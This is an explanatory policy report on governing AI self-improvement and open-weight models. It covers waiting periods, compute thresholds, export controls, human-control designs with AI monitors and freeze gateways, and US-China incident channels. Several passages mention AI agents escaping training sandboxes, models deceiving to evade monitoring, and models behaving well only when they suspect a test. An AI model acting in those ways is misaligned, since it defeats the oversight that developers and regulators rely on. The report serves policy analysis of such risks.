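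The proposal would let the company continue training a checkpoint while it waits. Blocking training as well would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Better methods could also accumulate unused, and the company could apply them all at once when training resumed.

Amodei's version depends on distinguishing capability research from other work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, during which staff may still use a new model for safety and security. Some work serves both capability and safety, such as a tool that finds errors in training code. But Anthropic already sorts outsiders' requests this way. Its June documentation, quoted in Willison (2026), describes safeguards that make Claude less effective at helping outsiders develop frontier models, for example by building training infrastructure or designing chips. A similar filter could help enforce the company's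 own wait, although staff could presumably bypass it more easily than outsiders.

### What 90 days would change

Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January. With a 90-day wait, the model can start helping with its successor on 1 April. Even if the successor were ready that same day, it couldn't help with a third model until 30 June. A year therefore has room for at most about four generations in which each model helps to build the next:

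365 ÷ 90 ≈ 4.1

The table's last column also accounts for training time. It assumes that each main training run takes 90 days, near the low end of outside estimates for the largest runs, and starts only after the previous model's wait has ended. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* briefly discusses the version with a nine-month wait.

| Wait | Generations a year if training were instant | Generations a year if training takes 90 days |
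|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 4.1 |
| 14 days | 26 | 3.5 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Nine months | 1.3 | 1.0 |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's 14-day wait would make only a small difference, while a 90-day wait would halve the number of generations. The 14-day wait would matter more if training became much faster, as people expect in a runaway loop.

The wait does not limit how much each generation can improve. Four generations in a year that each improve by 20 percent make a model about twice as capable (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1). If each generation doubles in capability, the model becomes 16 times as capable. The company can also collect ideas and chips while it waits, which may make the next improvement larger.

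A company can continue its research during the waiting period by using its previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were this short because the AI model already in use was only slightly behind the new one.

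Häggström, a critic who wants the companies to stop altogether, used a simpler calculation. He assumed that six more generations would lead to a point of no return and, to be generous to Amodei, that all progress would stop during each wait. Anthropic's 14-day wait would then delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. By the same method, a 60-day wait would delay it by 360 days, nearly three times Gould and Bostock's result. Most of that gap comes from his assumption that progress stops during the waits.

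Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the wait he proposes probably wouldn't add that much time. Gould and Bostock explain that a company with two nearly equal models loses little by setting one aside. This explanation doesn't depend on the speculative forecast behind their exact numbers. The wait is more useful for protecting testing time than for slowing progress. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which is a fair comparison if the agency really would lengthen the wait, as operators can push a rod in further.

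The fifth principle of his outline does set a separate limit on capability, with thresholds that would block the training or deployment of more capable models unless safety and security had improved to match. The plan is most specific about the wait, but these thresholds would determine how capable AI could become. He would also require a risk assessment whenever a company began to train a frontier model or use it internally.

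### OpenAI's limits without numbers

OpenAI proposed its own thresholds on the same day, based on the principles that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI didn't give a number for this threshold. It also didn't specify who would check that companies complied or what would happen to a company that didn't.

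A limit on perplexity has one advantage over the four lines above. It applies to the finished model, so nobody has to find out whether people or AI did the research. The limit would treat a dangerous jump the same whether human ideas or self-improvement caused it.

But perplexity doesn't measure gains made after pretraining, so a company could stay under the limit and still make its models far more capable. A shared limit would have to be measured on text that no developer had seen, kept by somebody with no model to sell, instead of on OpenAI's own code. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether people can still monitor the model, so someone would have to establish how perplexity relates to monitoring before choosing the number.

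Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, dismissed the OpenAI proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh for a first outline, since companies need a common measure before a common limit can be set. But he is right about the present effect, because the proposal would not require any company to change what it does now.

In an earlier policy statement, OpenAI also asked governments to set shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop, and wrote that meeting the bars should take priority over increasing capability. In the same statement, it said it aims to build automated AI researchers that work under human supervision, so it wants to keep developing this capability while governments set the limits.

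### Requiring human control

Other proposals leave the pace alone and concentrate on keeping people in charge of automated research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* starts from the Beijing red line and recommends four measures for companies whose AI agents significantly automate or accelerate the work. Developers should:

- continue to understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models, even as AI takes over those tasks;
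- detect agents that seriously misuse the company's computers, for instance by starting a training run nobody authorised;
- tell their governments promptly about potentially catastrophic risks from automated research;
- protect their most important AI software from theft by outsiders, staff or AI systems.

None of these rules directly requires a company to slow down. The first might slow companies down in practice, because people can understand only so much new work in a week. It is also the hardest to enforce. An inspector can test whether an alarm goes off when an agent starts an unauthorised run, but would need something like an oral examination to find out whether engineers understood their own training process. The other three rules are modest and could apply now.

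Ginns and colleagues published a much more detailed design on 7 December. The AI doing the research would work in a sandbox and could act only through a single gateway, which is software but not itself an AI model. The gateway would permit only approved kinds of action, record each one, and could stop the work at any time. Before a project began, people would sort the expected actions by risk. Routine work could run at full speed, but anything harder to reverse, such as a change to the next model's training or to the tests it must pass, would need a written justification and human approval.

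One AI model from the same company would check every action. A second, from a different company, would have to approve any non-routine action and would report to an independent panel. Either model could freeze the work, but only a person from the panel could lift the freeze. Creating or promoting a successor would always need a person's consent.

The design partly answers the objection that approval can become a formality, because it reserves people's attention for a few decisions. The second monitor is a practical problem. Anthropic wouldn't let METR publish details that might help its rivals, so it is unlikely to volunteer to let a rival's model watch its research. Ginns and colleagues acknowledge that this part needs either willing companies or a legal requirement. They tried the design on five imagined incidents based on behaviour seen in experiments, and it stopped three before they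 took effect. That is encouraging for a first design, but an exercise on paper can't show how it would perform against an AI actively looking for gaps.

Calls for firmer limits continued through 2026. The UN human rights chief made an appeal in September, and AI Safety Connect, which brings officials and AI safety researchers together, issued a statement on 24 September. Like the Beijing red line, these calls put pressure on companies and governments but don't bind them.

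### Companies giving themselves permission

For now, the company that wants to automate its research also decides whether it may, under a safety policy that its executives can change.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It may be right that a lone pause would achieve little, but the promise lasted only until keeping it looked harmful to the company. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests a similar escape clause for company speed limits, under which a company would promise not to advance faster than it safely could, unless that would leave it behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. This exception depends heavily on how "demonstrably" is judged. If each company judges its rivals for itself, all of them could use the exception at once.

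Anthropic has since slowed down anyway. It will extend the six-week delay to its next model if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. It also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused general releases of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the six-week delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

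These are real sacrifices, and better evidence of caution than a policy document. But Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, so Anthropic can end them when it likes. Anthropic adopted 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. That gap suggests how much he thinks one company can do alone.

Critics don't think it is enough. On 18 November, signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision, and had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. Their complaint about the company's incentives doesn't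 depend on such agreement, and the later delays only partly address it.

OpenAI's policy has also had some effect. In August, the company slowed its training after the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might reach the policy's Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning as part of the slowdown. In September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI separately reported that its largest planned run of one kind of training remained on hold while smaller runs continued. A company's own thresholds can therefore slow it down, but these pauses were set off by hacking ability and escaped agents, which are easier to notice than a gradual rise in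 the share of research done by AI.

OpenAI is also bound by commitments that state attorneys general secured when it restructured, which left its non-profit parent in control of safety and security decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that these commitments cover the choices behind the Hugging Face incident, such as how to test an unreleased model and how soon to resume training. If the group is right, public officials already have some say over OpenAI's internal research. They got it through charity law, which wouldn't apply to a company without a non-profit parent.

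### What state law requires for internal models

Most duties in the American state laws begin when a company offers a model to others, so a company that kept its best model for its own research could avoid many of them. Three provisions of California's SB 53 would still apply.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. It must send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. It must also report critical safety incidents, which include some internal events. For example, it must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

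The law's protection for whistleblowers may matter even more here, because outsiders rarely see how companies use AI internally. An employee who learns of a catastrophic danger can tell the authorities without breaking the law's confidentiality rules or losing their job. However, the company writes its own framework, so it could have AI run nearly all of its research and still comply fully with the law, as long as it described and followed some procedure for managing the risk.

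New York's amended law largely follows California's. From 2028, yearly audits in Illinois could add an outside check on whether companies keep the promises in their frameworks, including those about internal use. None of the three laws sets a waiting period, limits the pace of progress or requires permission before AI helps train a successor.

Amodei wants federal law to go further and let states be stricter still. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and also supports Amodei's view that complying with the rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Lawsuits alone would be a weak check on internal research, because outsiders can sue only after they have been harmed and found out where the harm came from.

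### Evaluators inside the company

A company could break a waiting period without anyone outside noticing, because an engineer would only have to ask the new model for help. Every rule in this area therefore needs somebody who can see which models staff use and for what.

Amodei's outline would require frontier companies to admit embedded evaluators, who would check compliance with rules on self-improvement. To check a waiting period, they could compare usage logs with the date a model was finished, and ask why work labelled as safety research had improved the next model's scores. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September and has begun working with them.

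Companies currently have a good deal of influence over their examiners. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, stresses that Anthropic commissioned METR's November study of the company's pace, and that METR has close ties to the industry. METR did report that Anthropic had publicly understated its acceleration, which counts against the suspicion that METR is too friendly. But an evaluator invited by a company has to consider whether it will be invited back, which is a good reason for the law to guarantee access.

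METR's review of 20 October shows what good outside examiners can find out. METR assessed the part of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment, where AI systems pursue aims their developer didn't intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause it, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. This matters for self-improvement because reassurance based on limited ability weakens as models become more capable, and automated research is meant to make them more capable.

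The examiners could also compare the public report with evidence that Anthropic had withheld. Some of the withheld examples led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which outsiders could not have discovered from the published version.

They could not establish that the models were safe. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. More access would help only partly, because nobody yet has a reliable way to tell a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

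Timing also limits outside review. METR's separate study of Anthropic's pace took 77 days. A review of that length would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Anthropic's 14 days would end about two months before such a review did, so a model could be helping to build its successor for that long before anyone outside had finished assessing it.

METR could publish its conclusions, but it also had no power to stop Anthropic from carrying on. An authority with the blocking power that Amodei proposes would soon face a finding like METR's, that the risk is probably low, but for a reason that may not hold for the next model. The law would have to specify whether such a finding is enough for a permit.

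## Why limits on open weights are hard to enforce

If a government forbids a company to publish a model's weights, it can enforce the ban against that company but has much less power over everyone else who might publish, copy or run a similar model. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could carry it out. Khawam thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A rule could apply to the developer, the site that hosts the files, the cloud provider, the chip supplier or the business that uses the model.

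### Where a rule could apply

The developer is the best place to apply a rule, because before publication one company holds all the copies. A ban would stop a law-abiding developer in the same country, but not a thief who steals the weights or a foreign company that publishes its own. The United States can punish foreign developers by putting them on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. But being listed doesn't stop them from publishing weights. Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, is on the list and still does. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China jointly report that an American frontier developer tested Zhipu's newest open model. In September, the developer found that it could build complete attacks on software flaws about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview,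 which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

A hosting site such as Hugging Face could remove a banned model and its modified versions, which would stop most casual users. A September 2026 article in Lawfare discusses reports that Washington was considering making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. People could still download a banned model's files from a site in another country or pass them on directly. When compressed to half a byte per parameter, which is common, a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes and fits on a portable hard drive. A site can recognise an exact copy by its hash, but changing a single weight changes the hash, so someone could fine-tune a banned model slightly, rename it and upload it again.

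Running a large model is harder than storing it. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) says the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Most users therefore rent computers or go through a company that hosts the model. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. A law could make these firms check their customers' identities and refuse to run certain models. Such a law would work better for companies that host particular models than for those that only rent out machines, which usually can't tell what a customer is running without inspecting private data. Attackers could also avoid these checks by using a foreign provider, buying their own machines, or choosing a smaller model that runs on ordinary hardware.

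Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls have historically worked far less well on digital goods than on physical ones. Officials can count chips and stop them at a border, and restricting chips limits how many organisations can train a frontier model and how many copies they can run. But a supplier can't tell whether a customer will use a chip to run a banned model or to forecast the weather, and chips already sold keep working. Companies can also use chips in another country over the internet. The US Commerce Department issued an interim rule covering this practice on 16 November, according to CNAS's *Unpacking the Remote Access Rule*.

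Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that semiconductor controls can delay China's progress but can't secure lasting American leadership. The controls may even encourage open release, because a Chinese developer short of chips can publish its weights and let other companies run the model, as Moonshot did.

A rule for business users is easy to enforce against companies with auditors and a reputation to lose. It could keep a model out of government offices and power stations, but it would do little to stop criminals from using the model. Hackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A rule about which models American companies may install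 would not have affected that attack.

Even honest businesses may not know which model they are using. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding platform, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

Rules at all these points would make a banned model less convenient to use and keep it out of most legitimate products. They would be least effective against a well-funded attacker, who can store the files, buy the hardware and ignore the law.

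### Export law and the order of June 2026

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that American export rules largely exempt software that is already widely distributed, partly to protect free access to information. The exemption makes sense for a textbook or an ordinary program, but it also means that the more widely a developer spreads dangerous weights, the harder it is for the government to control them as an export.

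A US rule from January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but did not control open-weight models, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, adds that the rule exempted closed models above that threshold if they were less powerful than the best open model. A Chinese company could therefore have exempted American closed models by publishing a more powerful open model. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before this exemption could be tested.

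In a letter of 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used a more improvised method against Anthropic. It required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets officials tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern (company statement quoted in Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

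The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison also quotes. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. He thinks the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to maintain while people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as exporting it to their home country, but only if someone "releases" the technology to them. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights. The department had also earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

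Officials could reply that people can copy some of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. The essay in Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled person can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it, yet the export rules don't count sharing object code with a foreigner as a release. By that comparison, ordinary use of Fable isn't an export just because someone might copy it through its answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

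The government would have a stronger case if it ordered a company not to hand over the weights themselves, because handing them over probably releases the technology. But it would have to act before publication, and the developer could still object on free-speech grounds. An article in Just Security argues that export licences for open models would end open access, because developers would have to check who their users were, and that the controls would do little about misuse at home.

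The June order took effect quickly only because Anthropic still controlled both models.

### How falling training costs erode a threshold

A law that applies above a fixed amount of training computation loses force as training methods improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take this much in two years:

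10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

By then, a developer could build an equally capable model with far less compute than California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. About five weeks later, the compute needed would also fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

The threefold figure is a round number for illustration, and the true rate may be rising. Cotra estimated that Anthropic's methods were improving two to three times as fast as before. If methods improve twice as fast, each year brings two years' worth of savings, so a threefold yearly fall becomes ninefold.

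| Years from now | Operations needed if they fall threefold a year | Operations needed if they fall ninefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²³ |

The last column probably overstates the speed for the whole industry, because Anthropic keeps many of its methods secret and other developers need time to find them. But developers can also save computation by training on a stronger model's answers. The House chairs cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect such answers from American models.

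Legislators could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but training would also get cheaper. At the threefold annual rate, a run that costs $90 million today would cost $10 million in two years, even if chip prices didn't fall. The rule would then cover many more developers, including small ones unknown to regulators.

A threshold based on measured ability wouldn't go out of date in this way. But more developers could still reach that ability, and a model that capable would be openly available once any one of them published its weights.

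### What a delay is worth

A national ban is therefore more likely to delay the spread of a dangerous ability than to prevent it. The delay lasts until somebody outside the government's reach publishes a comparable model. Hedlin names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open models, and all four are Chinese. An American ban on open release would gain very little time, because American companies aren't publishing the strongest open models. If it stopped a company from publishing one of the best closed models, it might gain a few months, which is how far open models trail closed ones. An American ban probably wouldn't slow China's own progress, according to another article in Just Security.

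How much those months help depends on what defenders do with them. Suppose defenders use a new closed model to find flaws in a company's software, and fix 10 percent of the remaining flaws each month. After six months, 53 percent of the flaws are left (0.9⁶), and after twelve months, 28 percent (0.9¹²).

An attacker may need only one flaw, so it matters more whether the defenders have fixed all of them. For a network that started with three flaws, and assuming that defenders find each one independently, the chance of that is:

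- after six months, (1 − 0.53)³ ≈ 10 percent
- after twelve months, (1 − 0.28)³ ≈ 37 percent

An extra six months would make many more networks safe in this example, although most would still have at least one flaw. If defenders fixed only 1 percent of the flaws each month, the chance that a network had none left would be below 0.2 percent even after a year. A hospital whose old equipment nobody updates is closer to this slower case. Preparing for an engineered virus could take even longer.

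The calculation also assumes that defenders have the strong model and attackers don't. A ban that kept small companies and public bodies from using capable models would waste some of the time it gained. The best use of a delay is probably to give defenders early access to closed models and help them install the fixes, which they can do whether or not the ban lasts.

### China's policy on open weights

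China's government is better placed than any other to delay the release of the next leading open model. Webster has no doubt that it could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so he concludes that officials didn't see DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping said that "we must" encourage open source and openness, and also called for security, controllability and better measures against loss of control. Some observers took his call for openness as a decision in favour of open release, but Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

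So far, openness has served China well. Companies around the world use Chinese models, the attention has helped start-ups find investors and staff, and the models' low prices have put pressure on what American companies charge. The House chairs see a more deliberate strategy. They report that China's State Council directed the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that researchers at a state academy described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". A start-up may serve the government's purpose even if it publishes its weights for its own reasons.

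Webster doubts that the Chinese government would restrict open models out of fear of dissidents. People in China must verify their identity to get online and use the main platforms, so officials could probably trace an attempt to organise opposition with AI. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible reason for restrictions.

By July, both governments had signalled that they might restrict open-weight models (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). On 16 October, China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of core model technology trained on sensitive national data. A researcher quoted in the article says that "important" large models would be restricted. Technology already public through open-source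 releases would be exempt. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and that exporters had to register certain transfers immediately, even though the rules were not final.

Under the draft, foreigners could keep using a restricted Chinese model through a website or app, but a company would need permission to deploy the model itself abroad. The American order of June did the reverse in practice, since it treated ordinary use of a hosted model as an export while published weights remained exempt. The Chinese approach fits the risk better, because only transferring the model itself is irreversible.

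It is less clear how strictly China will apply the rules. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with state television announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about two weeks later. The draft has not ended open release, but registration gives Beijing a way to refuse a later model.

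### American companies that rely on Chinese models

In April, two House committees chaired by Republicans John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino began investigating how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere use Chinese open-weight models. They published the results on 20 November (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS, Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so officials can't measure this use from spending.

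The chairs compare these models with the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison. The company estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer or Beijing changes the terms for newer ones, so the companies depend on China mainly for future versions. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

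The chairs' worry about hidden behaviour is harder to dismiss. They found that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, and a company can pass such a model on under a new name. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the chairs' 12 recommendations, including keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and creating an "AI bill of materials" that would show buyers which models a product contains. Such a list would have revealed the Moonshot model inside Composer 2 if Anysphere had filled it in honestly.

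The chairs also want an American initiative to build open-weight models that can compete on price and performance. Their recommendations are about whose open models American companies use and would not prevent anyone from publishing a dangerous one.

### Countries that depend on open weights

Many governments outside the United States and China rely on open weights for their national AI projects. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports figures from an index of 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions, 50 of which involve large language models. Of the 40 language model projects that disclosed how they were building their models, 19 started from an existing open-weight model, 17 built from scratch and four did both, so more than half relied at least partly on open weights.

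These countries have reason to worry about both China and the United States. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, saw China's draft export controls as a potential shift away from the country's long support for open models. Its October 2026 commentary, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, discusses the implications for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to build and run AI on its own terms. The American order of June had already raised fears that the United States would tightly control access to its models, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants*. Writing from Singapore, Jaipragas (2026) concludes in *Open or closed AI?* that smaller states should not pick a side early, since either power might cut them off.

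Open weights give these countries only partial independence, since those that can't train their own models still rely on others for new ones. The Centre for Future Generations warns that if Europe adopts Chinese models uncritically, it will swap one dependency for another (CFG). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) suggests that middle powers could keep some choice by working together, although none can match the United States or China on its own.

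The sovereignty objection is strongest against a ban on all capable open models. A narrower ban on models with dangerous abilities would have little effect on most public services. But a national cyber-defence agency needs a model good at hacking, and without open weights it would have to ask a foreign company or government for access.

Countries in that position have little reason to help enforce a ban that Washington or Beijing has written for them. People would also use these countries' hosting sites and data centres to download and run a banned model, so a ban would probably work better if it guaranteed the countries' defenders access to closed models.

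## International rules: what states have proposed and agreed

A ban that one country can't enforce alone would work better if other countries adopted it too. By early December 2026, governments had issued statements about frontier AI, agreed to warn each other about incidents and started discussing common standards, but no treaty limited open release or AI self-improvement.

### The call of 21 September

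As leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of governments in declaring that AI must remain under human control. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, contains three requests from the leaders, each to a different group.

The leaders ask companies for transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory" testing before deployment and enough access for outside evaluators to assess the risks. Unlike a company, a government can make testing mandatory for competing developers, but the leaders ask governments only to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

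Third, the leaders ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a capability threshold is crossed. They don't propose any thresholds or ask for the institution to have the power to stop a company.

The call mentions neither open weights nor self-improvement. Testing before deployment would still help with open release, but a company that used a new model only for its own research could argue that it had not deployed the model. Omitting open weights may have made the text easier to sign, since many governments build their national AI projects on open models.

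The call carried 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission when Finland published it. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries, and more leaders can still sign. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan or India. The governments that signed have no direct authority over the companies that worry them most, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek are based in the United States or China.

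States control access to their own markets. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the leaders' calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but wanted every country to go further by requiring licences before both development and release, making executives criminally liable, halting recursive self-improvement, and excluding companies that don't meet basic safety requirements from its market. Exclusion could hurt a company that sells subscriptions to a closed model. It would matter much less to a developer that gives its weights away, because people in that market could still download them.

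### What AI company staff asked for

On 28 July, eight weeks before the governments' call, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which was more specific about self-improvement than the call. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan.

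They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools for automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it.

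That request is modest, and signing the statement required no sacrifice and doesn't bind the signatories or their employers. It is still useful evidence because it came from rivals who would all have to obey the resulting rules. The request also fills a gap in the September call, since governments can't agree to a joint slowdown if nobody knows how to carry one out or verify it.

### The alert channel between Washington and Beijing

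The United States and China have made more progress on AI with each other than either has with the rest of the world. Their governments first held talks on it in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were badly matched because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent mainly political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes this mismatch to different aims. China treated the talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as it had climate talks, while the Americans saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

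Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks, and argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that he kept export controls on chips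 out of the proposal. Leaving them out probably made agreement easier, but chips are also the main physical thing that could be counted under a later deal on training.

Both governments announced the channel at the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their almost identical statements. The White House wrote of a channel for "SI incidents", short for Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, and the Chinese government wrote of "AI incidents". The two governments also set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. Wu's Associated Press article *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit but noted that some experts still valued the steps because working groups could keep problems from escalating.

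Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A prompt call from US officials could stop them from retaliating, much as the nuclear hotline lets leaders explain an accident.

The Hugging Face incident shows how such a channel could fail. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. If the target had been Chinese, the US government would have had nothing to report during those days. To be useful, the channel needs companies to notice incidents quickly and tell their governments. Even New York's 72-hour limit for reports would be slow for an attack in progress.

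A developer that has released open weights may not know that there is anything to report. With self-improvement, a company whose research is speeding up dangerously may have had nothing that counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the US and Chinese governments had not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

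Bessent expected the dialogue to cover more than emergencies. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Shared tests could especially help with open release, because a Chinese developer could run them on a model before publishing it.

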